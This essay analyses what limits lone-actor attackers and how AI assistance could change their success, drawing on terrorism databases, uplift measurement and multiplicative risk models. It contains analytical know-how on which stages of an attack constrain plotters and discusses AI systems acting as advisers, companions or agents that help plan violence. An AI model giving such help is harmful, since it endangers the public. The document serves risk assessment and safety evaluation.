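# What limits lone attackers, and what AI assistance would change

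## Lone attackers, the limits on them and the meaning of uplift

Lone-actor violence is planned and carried out by one person without direction or material help from a group. The attacks most people remember were unusually deadly. Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, and a gunman killed 51 at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, a review of 109 studies by Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder, cites Ramón Spaaij's work on 15 countries between 1968 and 2010, in which lone attackers typically killed few people because their abilities fell short of their intentions. According to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026*, the EU had 22 completed terrorist attacks in 2025, which killed six people in total. Lone actors carried out more than half of them. But half of the 22 were left-wing or anarchist attacks aimed mainly at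 buildings and vehicles, so attackers' limited abilities only partly explain the low death toll.

The low numbers need explaining, because written instructions for violence have been public for decades, first in print and then online. If lack of information were the main limit on lone attackers, the internet should have removed it long ago. Unlike a document, an AI model can answer questions about the user's own situation, at any hour and for as long as the user keeps asking. Whether this would increase the number of lone attackers who succeed, or the harm they do, depends on what is stopping them now.

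### Who counts as a lone actor

A *lone actor* is a person who plans and carries out an attack without direction or material help from a group, though lone actors often have social ties to other people. A *small cell* is two or a few people who plan an attack together without the resources of a large organisation. Both definitions apply whatever the motive. Most of the research is about terrorism, but according to *The Future of UK Counterterrorism*, a commentary from the British security institute RUSI, lone actors and small groups of peers often have more in common with people who commit non-ideological violence than with an al-Qaeda cell.

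Researchers have never agreed where to draw these lines. Kenyon and colleagues found that some definitions exclude anyone with outside support. Others allow one or two accomplices, or even an organisation giving orders, provided that one person carries out the attack. A workshop in The Hague in January 2015 tried to settle on a definition for a European database. *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Bakker and de Roy van Zuijdewijn, 2015), the record of the meeting, reports that most participants could agree on a single perpetrator with an ideological motive, acting without direct support or direction. The organisers then widened the working definition to include small cells, to avoid discarding cases before anyone had studied them.

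Participants who wanted to count only individuals argued that people come to violence differently when they have peers. Those who would include cells of two or three were concerned with detection, and so with whether the plotters communicated with the outside world. A closed pair may do so no more than a single person. Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues (2019), in *End of the Lone Wolf*, firmly favour counting only individuals, arguing that peer pressure and the pull between leader and follower begin as soon as two people plan together. But pairs resemble individuals in some respects. A British study described in Police Professional's *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study* treated pairs as a separate category and found that the internet mattered a good deal to both lone actors and pairs, and less to groups. It seems best to keep the terms for individuals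 and small cells separate, and to judge from the evidence when the difference matters.

A more basic objection is that hardly anyone in these databases was alone. Schuurman and colleagues report that 78 percent of lone actors had met with outside encouragement or justification for violence, a figure that Kenyon and colleagues trace to an analysis of 55 cases. In just under a third of the cases that Schuurman and colleagues studied, others had given concrete help with the preparations, and the people they helped were not lone actors on a strict definition. Not all of them had chosen to act alone. Brunon Kwiecien, arrested in Poland in 2012 on suspicion of planning an attack on parliament, appears to have continued alone only after he failed to recruit others.

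The number of plots attributed to lone attackers depends heavily on the definition. In START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), a brief from a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, two thirds of the plots involved one person. Only 14 percent involved a true loner, with no outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with people he took to be like-minded. Those loners had some success more often than teams did. The comparison rests on about twenty plots, so it is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that isolation is purely a handicap, since people who could help a plotter may also report him.

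Ties to others give lone attackers encouragement, advice and sometimes practical help. A chatbot can give advice and at least imitate encouragement, but it cannot, for example, rent a storage unit for them. The participants at The Hague had already asked how far an online community could replace a group of peers, and the same question now applies to chatbots.

### How plots end

A plot is *completed* if the plotter carries it out, *failed* if he tries but does not succeed, *foiled* if other people stop him, and *abandoned* if he gives it up himself.

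The large databases do not all keep these four apart. START counts a plot as failed when the plotters themselves were the cause, whether they made a mechanical mistake or changed their minds. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023), a study of extremist crime in the United States, likewise gives a decision to abandon the attack as an example of failure in its coding rules. This grouping is harmless for many purposes but not here, because a person who lost his nerve and a person whose weapon did not work faced different obstacles, and an adviser might help with only one of them. START also allows for plots that partly failed and were partly foiled.

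A "completed" attack is one that was carried out, regardless of how much harm it did. Jensen and colleagues found that about 28 percent of plots by individuals and groups to kill or injure at least four people ended with the use of a weapon against a target, but only 9 percent produced four or more victims. Any account of what limits lone attackers therefore has to explain both why most plots never reach an attack and why most of the attacks that do happen cause less harm than intended.

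### Four candidate limits

Four things might be doing the limiting, and each has a plain counterpart in ordinary life.

*Instructions* describe what a task involves and in what order. A visitor trying to reach a house in an unfamiliar city without a map or an address lacks instructions, and can find the house once someone provides them.

*Practical skill* is the ability to carry out a task in the physical world, which is different from having read how to do it. Someone who has read every book on swimming but has never been in the water probably can't swim. Studies of laboratory and weapons work suggest that part of this skill can't be written down.

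*Persistence* means keeping up motivation and effort through delay, fear and failure. People who give up on writing a novel in their spare time mostly know how to write sentences and own a computer. They stop because the work is long, the early chapters are bad and nobody is waiting for the rest. A plotter faces the same difficulties and a moral obstacle too. Schuurman and colleagues note that most people must overcome an inner barrier to hurt or kill others, and that extremist ideas and authority figures can help them do so. *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?*, a study of British lone actors that drew on non-public records, treats capability as partly psychological for the same reason. The vast majority of its subjects had to become psychologically as well as technically able to carry out an attack.

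*Opportunity* is access to weapons and targets, and the ability to avoid being noticed in time. A skilled and determined burglar still lacks opportunity if the door is locked and a neighbour is at the window. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman use the word more broadly. Their "four pillars of opportunity", which Kenyon and colleagues describe, are weapons, targets, tools and training, and facilitating conditions. This section treats training as part of practical skill, because an AI model might improve a person's training without improving their access to a target.

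These limits are harder to separate in real cases than in theory. Europol reports that in September 2025 two young men in Belgium tried to make explosives and were detected because they had searched the internet for how to do it. They lacked instructions, and looking for them lost them the opportunity to attack. A database would list the plot as foiled, but that label wouldn't show that the men also lacked the knowledge they needed.

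### Uplift and its baseline

*Uplift* is how much better a person does with AI than a similar person does with the internet alone. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that uplift should be a core measure of AI safety, in place of the usual test of whether a model ever produces dangerous text. They point out that testers who try to get harmful answers out of a model tend to stop once an answer appears. This doesn't show whether anyone could have used the answer or found it elsewhere.

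An invented example shows why the baseline matters. Suppose that hundreds of amateurs each try to repair an old clock. With no help, 5 in 100 succeed. With the internet, 20 in 100 do, and with both the internet and an AI model, 25 in 100 do. The success rate with the model is five times the rate with no help, but only a quarter higher than the rate with the internet alone. The smaller figure is the right measure of what the model adds, because people attempting a repair, or an attack, can already use the internet. The groups being compared must also have similar skills. If trained clockmakers used the model and beginners used only the internet, the comparison would attribute the clockmakers' skill to the model.

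Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is people's performance with the AI model and H is their performance with ordinary tools. A value of 1 means no uplift. They also ask for a third test, in which the AI system attempts the task alone. Without it, an experimenter cannot tell whether people worked with the AI or only passed along its finished work.

The ratio is useful for comparing unlike tasks, but it can mislead in two ways. First, a rise from 1 success in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 gives the same U as a rise from 10 in 100 to 50 in 100, though the two would affect the public very differently. Second, if nobody in the unaided group succeeds, H is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people an ability they lacked, but in a small trial it can happen by chance. If one unaided person in ten could do the task,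 a group of twenty would still produce no successes about one time in eight.

Besides information, the internet offers forums and chat groups where people with violent ideas find sympathy and an audience. Some lone actors use these as a substitute for the group they never joined, so the baseline for persistence is already fairly high. A chatbot that keeps a plotter motivated provides uplift only to the extent that it does so better than the strangers he could talk to anyway.

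### Advisers, companions and agents

"AI assistance" covers at least three kinds of help. An *adviser* answers questions, and the person then acts on the answers. Europol reports that extremists have used AI applications in roughly this way, for preliminary research on attacks. A *companion* keeps up a conversation over weeks or months, and the person may come to rely on it for approval as much as for information. An *agent* does some of the work itself, for instance by searching, writing software or using websites while the person does something else. The same model can fill all three roles, sometimes within a single week.

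The roles affect different limits. An adviser is most directly an alternative to written instructions, and possibly to a teacher if it can help a person understand his own mistakes. A companion, where it matters, is likely to affect a person's persistence. It could do so in either direction, since steady conversation can talk someone out of a plan as well as further into it. An agent can reduce the effort and skill a person needs for computer work, but still leaves most physical work to him.

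They also call for different evidence. A trial lasting an afternoon can provide some evidence about an adviser but almost none about a companion. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly criticize standard safety tests for failing to capture harms that emerge through sustained back-and-forth. No ethical experiment could spend six months encouraging someone to be violent, so evidence about companions has to come mainly from real cases, which are untidy. For agents, the important test is the one in which the AI system works alone.

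### What public evidence can show

Public knowledge comes from three sources, each of which misses something: records of past plots, controlled trials, and a few recent attacks and plots in which the people involved had used chatbots.

Records of plots are most complete for attacks that were carried out. Hegghammer and Ketchley, in *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, call the tendency of plots to derail "plot attrition", and they warn that researchers who count only executed attacks may reach different results from those who also count plots. Adding foiled plots helps, but the information on them is patchy. The University of Oslo's *Foiled plots the untapped data resource* describes a chronology of European jihadism that includes a foiled plot only when there is sound evidence of intention, of a target or an attack in the making, and of material steps towards it. Jensen and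 colleagues similarly require at least one practical step. These rules are sensible, but they exclude anyone who brooded for a year and then dropped the idea. Abandoned plots must therefore be badly undercounted, and the records must understate how often a lack of persistence stops attackers. Some foiled plots may instead overstate what the plotter could do, because undercover officers supplied an inert weapon and nobody can now tell whether the plotter would have obtained a real one.

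Trials can isolate the effect of AI, which case records cannot, but only on safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, and with volunteers who do not want to hurt anyone. Their results also go out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes rapid improvement in every domain the institute tested, so a trial that found little uplift from an older model does not show that a newer one would also provide little.

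Readers can judge which limit matters most if they know roughly at what stage plots ended, who or what ended them, and how many people were harmed. An exact explanation of why a particular weapon failed would add very little to that judgement, and it would help the next plotter correct the fault.

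## How separate limits combine to hold down harm

A plotter has to get past every obstacle in his way, and any one of them is enough to stop him. The simplest model of this is a multiplication. If he passes the first stage with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂ and so on through k stages, his chance of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

and the harm to expect in a year is

expected harm = N × P × H

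where N is the number of people who set out on a plot that year and H is the average harm that a successful plot does.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a model of this kind, a "risk chain", to work out who would be most likely to cause a biological disaster. They assumed that an actor's chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, and that a few actors are very powerful while a great many are weak. In their model, the likely culprit is powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous, because a disadvantage at each step compounds. For example, over six steps, one skilled actor who passes each step nine times in ten can expect 0.53 successes, while a hundred amateurs who pass each step three times in ten can expect 0.07 between them. Over three steps, the figures are 0.73 and 2.7. Sandberg and Nelson likewise found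 that weaker actors quickly overtake stronger ones as the number of necessary steps falls. An AI system that completed a whole step for its user would shorten the chain, and amateurs would gain most.

Economists use the same arithmetic for ordinary production. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) is named after the part that malfunctioned and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, one of thousands of components. In its model, a product requires n tasks, and expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where each q is the share of the product's full value that remains after one worker's performance. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty, or one who always reduces the product's value by 5 percent. The second reading is useful here because many attacks go ahead but do much less harm than the attacker intended.

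Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one. An improvement in one task is therefore worth more when the other tasks are done well, which is why firms in his model group skilled workers together. A lone actor performs every task himself, so his worst ability counts in full unless he can get help with it. Kremer's reasoning also implies that the same help produces more extra successes among people who are already good at everything else.

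### Six stages with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up. A plotter has a 0.9 chance of finding adequate instructions, a 0.3 chance of persisting, a 0.5 chance of getting access to the means, a 0.2 chance of having enough practical skill, a 0.5 chance of staying unnoticed and a 0.6 chance of reaching the target. (Opportunity is split into three stages because different things can go wrong in each.) Multiplying these gives him a 0.81 percent chance of success, so he fails more than 99 times in 100 even though he has at least an even chance at four of the six stages.

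| Stage | Chance of passing | Overall chance if this stage were certain | Largest possible gain (1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.9 | 0.90% | 1.1 times |
| Persistence | 0.3 | 2.70% | 3.3 times |
| Access to means | 0.5 | 1.62% | 2 times |
| Practical skill | 0.2 | 4.05% | 5 times |
| Staying unnoticed | 0.5 | 1.62% | 2 times |
| Reaching the target | 0.6 | 1.35% | 1.7 times |

The last column follows because no probability can exceed 1, so help at a stage that people pass with probability p can multiply the total by at most 1/p. In this example, perfect instructions would raise the total by only 11 percent, while doubling the chance of passing the skill stage would double it.

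Sandberg and Nelson found that when stages differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit. Part of the reason is that doubling the chance of passing any stage doubles the chance of overall success, but only a hard stage has room for a doubling. Their S-shaped curve relating ability to the chance of passing adds to the effect. On the logistic, the most familiar curve of that shape, a small gain in ability raises the chance of passing, p, by a percentage proportional to 1 − p. The same small gain therefore raises the chance by eight times as large a percentage at the skill stage in the table as at the instructions stage.

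Modest help at several stages can matter as much as a large gain at one. If an AI model raised the chances of persisting, getting the means and having the skill by a factor of 1.3 each, the overall chance of success would rise by a factor of 1.3³, or about 2.2. A trial that measured uplift on a single task would miss most of this increase, and a small trial might not detect a 30 percent gain. Obstacles multiply in the same way. Halving the chance of staying unnoticed, from 0.5 to 0.25, would cancel a doubling of the chance of having the skill, even if the police knew nothing about the plotter's abilities.

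In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to put real estimates into such a model for computer crime. They asked a handful of cybersecurity experts how likely criminals were to pass one step of an attack on a large company, assuming they had completed the earlier steps. The starting figure was a 25 percent chance without AI. The experts estimated 30 to 35 percent with the AI models of early 2025, and 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve every task in a standard set of hacking problems. If the other steps stayed the same, the early-2025 figures would make a successful attack 1.2 to 1.4 times as likely.

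The experts were to assume that the criminals could use the model's abilities, so safeguards enter the calculation separately. If half of plotters never use an AI model, or get only refusals from it, a doubling among the rest raises the total by 50 percent.

### When the stages depend on each other

Multiplying average pass rates gives the right answer only if people who pass one stage are no more likely than anyone else to pass the next. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger study of cyberattacks, deals with this by making each probability conditional on the stages before it. The figure for skill, for example, is the chance that someone who persisted has the skill. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the right answer however closely the stages depend on each other. They are hard to find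 because records rarely show what a person who gave up in the second month would have managed in the sixth.

Suppose 20 people in 100 persist and 20 in 100 have the skill. If the two traits are unrelated, 4 people pass both stages, but if the same 20 people have both traits, all 20 pass. In the second case, simple multiplication would understate the danger by a factor of five and overstate what AI could add. Giving perfect skill to all 100 would produce no further successes, since everyone who lacked skill would have given up anyway. The 1/p rule still holds if p is the share of people passing the other stages who also pass this one, which is 1 here. When abilities cluster in the same people, help at a single stage therefore matters less, and only help at several stages at once would get the other 80 through.

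Success at one stage can make another harder, since the people who could make a plotter more capable may also report him. An AI adviser could offer help with less of that risk, so it would matter more than its effect on skill alone suggests, although the record of the conversation may become evidence. People whose first efforts go well also have more reason to continue, so an adviser that directly improved only skill might raise the table's numbers for both skill and persistence.

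### Trying again

The example gave the plotter one chance at each stage. People who fail at something in private can often repeat it. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is 67 percent. Doubling the chance per try to 40 percent raises the five-try figure to 92 percent, only about 1.4 times as high. An adviser therefore helps a very persistent person less, because that person would probably have succeeded without it. These figures assume that tries are independent, which they seldom are. People learn from their mistakes, which raises their later chances, but some keep repeating the same mistake.

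The number of attempts people make depends on how long they keep going. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that of the people who would put at least a month into a biological plot, about 32 percent would continue for three months, 16 percent for six, 8 percent for a year and 4 percent for two. From three months on, roughly half drop out each time the duration doubles. He based these estimates on past plots and a survey of specialists and forecasters, then compared them with figures on dieting, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. They are highly uncertain, and his range for a year runs from 2 to 30 percent.

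This pattern can go into the formula, with persistence now counted as the number of tries and no longer as a separate stage. Suppose everyone makes a first try, half make a second, one in three make a third, one in four make a fourth, and so on. If each try has a 0.2 chance of success, about 40 percent of people eventually succeed. If each has a 0.4 chance, 61 percent do, or about 1.5 times as many. That increase is between those for people who try once and people who always try five times.

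Righetti concludes that an AI system would have to help people who stop after three to six months, because most novices would be in that group. Few of them would benefit from help that became useful only after a year of work. Saving time could therefore matter more than raising the skill a person eventually reaches, and a trial that recorded only whether people finished would not show this.

A plotter can retry a failed step in his preparation only until he is arrested, and each try takes time and may attract attention. If every try carried a one in five chance of discovery, only about a third of plotters would still be free after five tries. Help that reduced the number of failed tries would then improve a plotter's chances of both completing the step and staying unnoticed, so simply multiplying the separate chances would understate the effect of that help.

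### More people, and other plans

The repetition formula also applies to many people who try once each. *Quantitative Assessment of the Risk of Introduction of Brucellosis From Ethiopia*, a study of a livestock disease, applies it to consignments of imported animals, any one of which might carry the infection. If a hundred plotters each have the 0.81 percent chance from the example, the chance that at least one succeeds is 56 percent. Doubling each plotter's chance raises that to about 80 percent, so a change that makes little difference to any single plotter can considerably increase the risk to the public.

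N may also rise above a hundred, because more people may try if success looks easier. In Righetti's AI scenario, the yearly share of people who attempt an attack doubles among those without specialist training and stays the same among specialists, but these are assumptions, not measurements. If both attempts and the chance of success doubled, expected harm would rise fourfold. The increase could be smaller, because newcomers who were previously put off by the difficulty may also be the quickest to give up, which would lower the average chance of success.

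In Murray and colleagues' nine models of cyberattacks, no single factor accounted for most of AI's effect. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed. The nine experts they consulted disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. The disagreement still means that the least certain parts of the formula are N and H, which trials of AI help do not measure.

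Plotters can also change plans. In *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, an economics paper in the same line of work as Kremer's, the weak-link effect depends on inputs being complementary, meaning that none can replace another. The weak-link model fits poorly where substitutes exist. Righetti suggests that many would-be attackers are unwilling to spend long on a difficult weapon because simpler forms of violence are available.

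Substitution reduces the effect of AI on the number of attacks. Suppose that half of those who fail at the ambitious plan in the example turn to a simple one, which works one time in ten. About 5.8 percent of plotters then carry out some attack. Doubling skill in the ambitious plan raises this to 6.5 percent, an increase of only 13 percent, because most attackers were already using the simple plan. If the ambitious attack does ten times as much harm as the simple one, the same doubling raises total harm by 62 percent, so harm could grow substantially even if the number of attacks barely changed.

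A more fundamental objection is that fixed probabilities are unsuitable for modelling people's choices. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed a Department of Homeland Security model that followed biological attacks through many branching stages. Experts had supplied probabilities for terrorists' decisions, as they might for a natural disaster. The committee objected that terrorists observe defences and adjust to them, so the analysis should calculate the probability of a decision rather than take it as an input. It also thought that a first attack would change every value in the model.

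The objection is a good one, and it weakens some of the arithmetic above. Halving the chance of staying unnoticed cancels a doubling of skill only if plotters carry on as before, but some would choose a plan that exposed them less and others would give up. A more elaborate model would not necessarily do better. The same committee found the department's tree needlessly complicated and advised merging its stages wherever possible. Six rough stages are enough to compare one kind of help with another, but their product is too uncertain to use as a forecast. If each of the six estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 64.

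### Harm per success

H may be the hardest term in the formula to estimate, because it depends heavily on rare, very large attacks. Studies cited in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* find that casualties from terrorism follow a power law, with most events small and a few enormous. For chemical and biological attacks, the paper uses a rule that an attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely. Under that rule, for every 100 attacks that killed one person, about 32 would kill ten, 10 would kill a hundred and 3 would kill a thousand. The three largest of these 145 attacks would account for about two thirds of the deaths.

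Extending the list to still larger attacks would raise the average again, so H depends mostly on where the list stops. The paper calls its extrapolation naive, and the rule may well be too pessimistic for lone attackers using ordinary weapons. But wherever harm is this uneven, AI's effect on the typical attack is a poor guide to its effect on total harm. Three more attacks of the largest size would add about 2 percent to the number of attacks but 68 percent to the number of deaths.

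## What the records of lone attacks show

Researchers have built several databases that can be used to estimate how many plots become attacks and how many people those attacks kill. Most rely on news reports and court documents, and their designs differ enough to produce very different estimates.

Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert assembled one of the most influential for *Bombing Alone* (2014), a study of 119 lone-actor terrorists. Kenyon and colleagues report that 41 percent of these people had criminal convictions, a third had tried to recruit others, and one in six had sought some kind of approval from a religious, political or other leader. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, started from the same list. They ranked the 119 by how much information existed about their preparations, kept 43 and added 12 others, eight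 of them Dutch. For each of the 55 they recorded 198 variables on how the person became motivated and able to attack. The cases come from Europe and North America and run to 2015. (The article gives the starting year as 1986 in one place and 1978 in another.)

The Countering Lone-Actor Terrorism project, run by a group of European research institutes, tried to find every lone-actor plot in 30 European countries between 2000 and 2014. Its *Lone-Actor Terrorism Analysis Paper* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) describes 98 plots, 79 by individuals, 12 by pairs and 7 by trios. Great Britain had 38 of the plots, and ten countries had none. *Lone-Actor Terrorism in Europe* (Craciunas and Muro, 2025) covers a longer period, 2001 to 2021, but fewer cases, with 56 attacks and plots by 46 people. Craciunas and Muro describe these as a sample of cases that received press coverage, not a full count.

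Jensen and colleagues built a United States dataset that includes completed, failed and foiled plots. It covers 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes by individuals and groups from 1990 to 2021. Excluding financial crimes leaves 1,201, of which 958 were plots to kill or injure people.

These sources overlap a good deal. Of the 109 studies that Kenyon and colleagues reviewed, 49 examined only one case or a few, and several of the larger ones draw on the same lists of people. Two studies may therefore agree because they counted the same attackers.

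### How many plots become attacks

| Records | Cases | Share that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, 2000–2014 | 98 plots by one to three people | 73% |
| Europe and North America, to 2015 | 55 well-documented lone actors | 74% |
| United States, 1990–2021 | 958 violent plots by individuals and groups | about 35% |
| England and Wales, sentenced 1983–2021 | Convicted lone actors | 30% |

Lone plotters in Europe as a whole were probably not more than twice as successful as those in England and Wales. Most of the spread probably comes from how researchers found their cases. Ellis and colleagues started with the Global Terrorism Database, which, as Jensen and colleagues point out, does not include foiled plots. They then searched the news and consulted national experts, but their sample probably still favoured completed attacks. Schuurman and colleagues probably favoured them too by choosing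 the best-documented cases, since an attack attracts more journalists than an early arrest does.

The American and British figures are skewed the other way. US investigators have used informants to stop many plots early, and each of these counts as a foiled plot. START's *Comparing Failed, Foiled, Completed and Successful Terrorist Attacks*, which covers only jihadist plots, found that outside intervention wholly or partly foiled 82 percent of the American cases. The figure for England and Wales comes from a study of convicted people, which excludes attackers who died in their attacks.

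Comparisons within one dataset are safer, because the same rules apply to everyone in it. *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024), the British study that treated pairs as a separate category, used specialist risk assessments of 143 people. According to Nottingham Trent University (2024), 30 percent of the lone attackers completed their plans, compared with 40 percent of the pairs and 41 percent of those in groups. With only 143 people in three categories, a gap of eleven points could easily be due to chance. In the European data, 60 of 79 individuals launched an attack, as did 6 of 12 pairs and 6 of 7 trios, so the rate did not rise or fall consistently with group size. Schuurman and colleagues cite American research that also found a lower completion rate for lone actors. Working alone may therefore be a handicap, but there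 is little evidence that it is a large one.

Plotters' goals made a much bigger difference. In Jensen and colleagues' data, plotters used their weapon in 77 percent of plots against property, 52 percent of plots to harm fewer than four people and 28 percent of plots to harm four or more. Changes in goals also affect success rates over time. The share of American plots that achieved their immediate goal fell from 48 percent in the 1990s to 25 percent in 2011–2021. Law enforcement expanded greatly in that time, but plotters also moved from damaging property to attempting mass casualties, which rarely succeeds.

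### Deaths per attack

The most cited comparison comes from Ramón Spaaij. As Schuurman and colleagues report it, lone attackers killed an average of 0.62 people per incident and groups about 1.60. Both averages include the many attacks that killed nobody.

Lone attacks are not always less deadly than group attacks. Kenyon and colleagues describe a study of Afghanistan from 1997 to 2013 in which lone and group attacks were about equally deadly and equally likely to succeed. Brian Phillips found that lone actors were far less deadly than other terrorists across 15 countries, but the United States was an exception, possibly because firearms are easier to get there.

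The figures are also deaths per attack, not per attacker. If a typical group attack involved three people, its 1.60 deaths would come to 0.53 per attacker, slightly below the lone attacker's 0.62. So although group attacks kill more people on average, the comparison does not show that a lone attacker is less capable than the average member of a group.

Cengiz and Karademir's *Lone-Actor Terrorism: Patterns, Lethality, and Policy Imperatives* covers 923 attacks in 64 countries from 2010 to 2024. This newer and much larger collection gives a similar impression. About 28 percent of the attacks killed at least one person, and the average attack killed 1.02 people and injured 4.4. Half of the attacks took place in Israel and the Palestinian territories, so these averages depend heavily on one conflict.

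In the European database, 76 percent of plots killed nobody and 58 percent injured nobody. The median number of deaths per plot is zero, but the mean is 1.99. Breivik's attack, one of the 98 plots, caused 77 of the 195 deaths, or about 40 percent. Without it the mean falls to 1.22, and a database that stopped at the end of 2010 would not include it.

*Lone-Actor Terrorism Policy Paper 2* (Palombi and Gomis, 2016), which analyses the same data, calls Breivik an "effective outlier". It warns that including such people in an average hides how ineffective the rest were, since only 24 of the 72 attacks killed anyone. It concludes that the threat at the time did not justify stronger laws or new powers for the security services. The paper seems right about the typical plotter, but its policy conclusion is less convincing because untypical plotters do so much of the harm. Breivik and two others,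 who killed ten and seven people respectively, caused nearly half of all the deaths in the database.

Schuurman and colleagues argue that the popular image of the lone attacker as isolated, stealthy and deadly was built from exceptions, with Breivik and Ted Kaczynski the prime examples. Breivik was patient, disciplined and extremely lethal. He claimed to have thought about his attack for almost a decade and spent at least a year on direct planning. Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, killed three people in 16 bombings between 1978 and 1995. His 0.19 deaths per attack is well below the lone-actor average. He was exceptional because he carried on for 17 years before the authorities identified him, which deaths per attack doesn't measure.

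Craciunas and Muro note that Breivik tried and failed to fit into several far-right groups and online circles, and invented an organisation of which he was the only member, so working alone was not simply his preference either. Very few people have combined his patience and discipline with his intentions. The records contain too few of them to estimate how common such people are, or whether their number is changing.

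### What "unsophisticated" means

Studies of lone attackers regularly call their attacks unsophisticated, meaning that they required little money, organisation, special knowledge or outside help, not that they were impulsive. Schuurman and colleagues found at least a rudimentary plan in 71 percent of their cases and a spontaneous decision in only 11 percent. Preparation usually began months or years before the attack or arrest. In an American study that Kenyon and colleagues describe, 63 percent of 35 lone actors had planned at length.

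The preparation was often long but seldom elaborate. Only 13 percent of the 55 people tried to raise extra money. Others helped 16 percent of them with planning and 29 percent with preparation. A study of 476 terrorist incidents in the United States, cited by Schuurman and colleagues, found that groups and cells carried out three times as many preparatory acts as lone actors. Some of that difference arises because people who work together have to recruit and coordinate, so a lone actor's shorter list of preparations is not in itself a sign of incompetence.

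The American data suggest a faster process. In the most recent decade that Jensen and colleagues studied, 90 percent of plots took less than a year from the first choice of a target to the attack or arrest, and some took only a few weeks. The two findings are compatible because Schuurman and colleagues counted activities that often came before the choice of a target, such as joining a radical circle or acquiring a weapon for some other reason. They also selected people whose preparations had left a detailed record, and someone who decides and acts within two weeks leaves little to document.

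Unsophisticated attacks can still cause serious harm. Craciunas and Muro describe most attacks in their sample as simple, with few or no deaths, but they also mention the 2016 attack in Nice, which was simple and killed 86 people. A researcher who uses either complexity or harm as a stand-in for the other will misjudge some of the worst cases.

How much better advice would change lone attacks depends on why they are simple. Schuurman and colleagues write that lone actors either prefer simple methods or have to use them because they lack resources and know-how. Better advice might lead to more ambitious attacks if they have to use simple methods, but it would change less if they prefer those methods for being quicker and less likely to go wrong. The records mostly describe what people did, not what they considered and rejected, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

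### Who is missing

The records miss many small attacks as well as the people who gave up. Hungary has no cases in the database of Ellis and colleagues because the researchers, who knew of xenophobic violence there, could not find detailed enough reports to include it. Leaving out abandoned plots makes lone actors look more successful than they are, and leaving out minor attacks makes the average attack look deadlier.

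Closed records, such as those used in the England and Wales study and *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?*, help with part of this problem. But officials open files only on people they have noticed, so these records are no more likely than newspapers to include someone who quietly lost interest.

Choosing cases for their rich documentation gives researchers more detail on each person but makes the group less representative, because people who talked a lot, wrote a lot or went through a long trial are more likely to be included. Schuurman and colleagues had Dutch police files for five cases and relied on published material for most of the rest.

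That study's first author also did all the coding himself, and nobody formally tested whether a second person would have made the same judgements. Four assistants gathered information on nine cases, but he checked it and decided how to code it. A single coder is likely to be consistent, and using one does not bias the results in any obvious direction. But if he had an unusual idea of what counted as "planning", it affected all 55 cases. Jensen and colleagues had two people code about 15 percent of their cases, and Ellis and colleagues had different teams code the same sample cases and compare the results.

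Schuurman and colleagues report how often they lacked information, and the gaps are sometimes large. They found that 35 percent of their subjects took firearms training but had no information on another 29 percent, so the true share could be anywhere from 35 to 64 percent. They suggest that limited expertise with weapons may explain why lone attackers kill fewer people than groups. That is plausible, but a figure this uncertain is weak support for it.

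The results depend partly on how each database defines a lone attack. Ellis and colleagues include small cells and some school shooters who had a political message. The category that covers those school shooters and people of mixed ideology accounts for 58 of the 195 deaths in the European database. Craciunas and Muro discuss the 2024 attack in Southport, England, in which a 17-year-old killed three children at a dance workshop. Prosecutors found no political motive and called it a mass killing, not terrorism, so most of these databases would exclude it. The attacker's motive matters for the law and for prevention, but it has little to do with whether he lacked knowledge, skill or access.

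A further weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Jensen and colleagues criticise much of the field, including the study of 119 lone actors, for looking only at the most violent and successful extremists. This slightly overstates the problem, since some of the 119 were in custody before they could attack. But the criticism is generally fair, because the finding that 41 percent of lone actors had criminal convictions doesn't show what helped them succeed unless we also know the share among those who failed or gave up.

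### Which limit was decisive

In the data of Jensen and colleagues, outsiders foiled about half of all plots, and only 8 percent failed because of the plotters' own errors or faulty weapons. But a plot labeled "foiled" may also have faced other obstacles, as would be the case for the Belgian plot of 2025, so these figures don't establish that policing is the main obstacle or that a lack of skill hardly matters.

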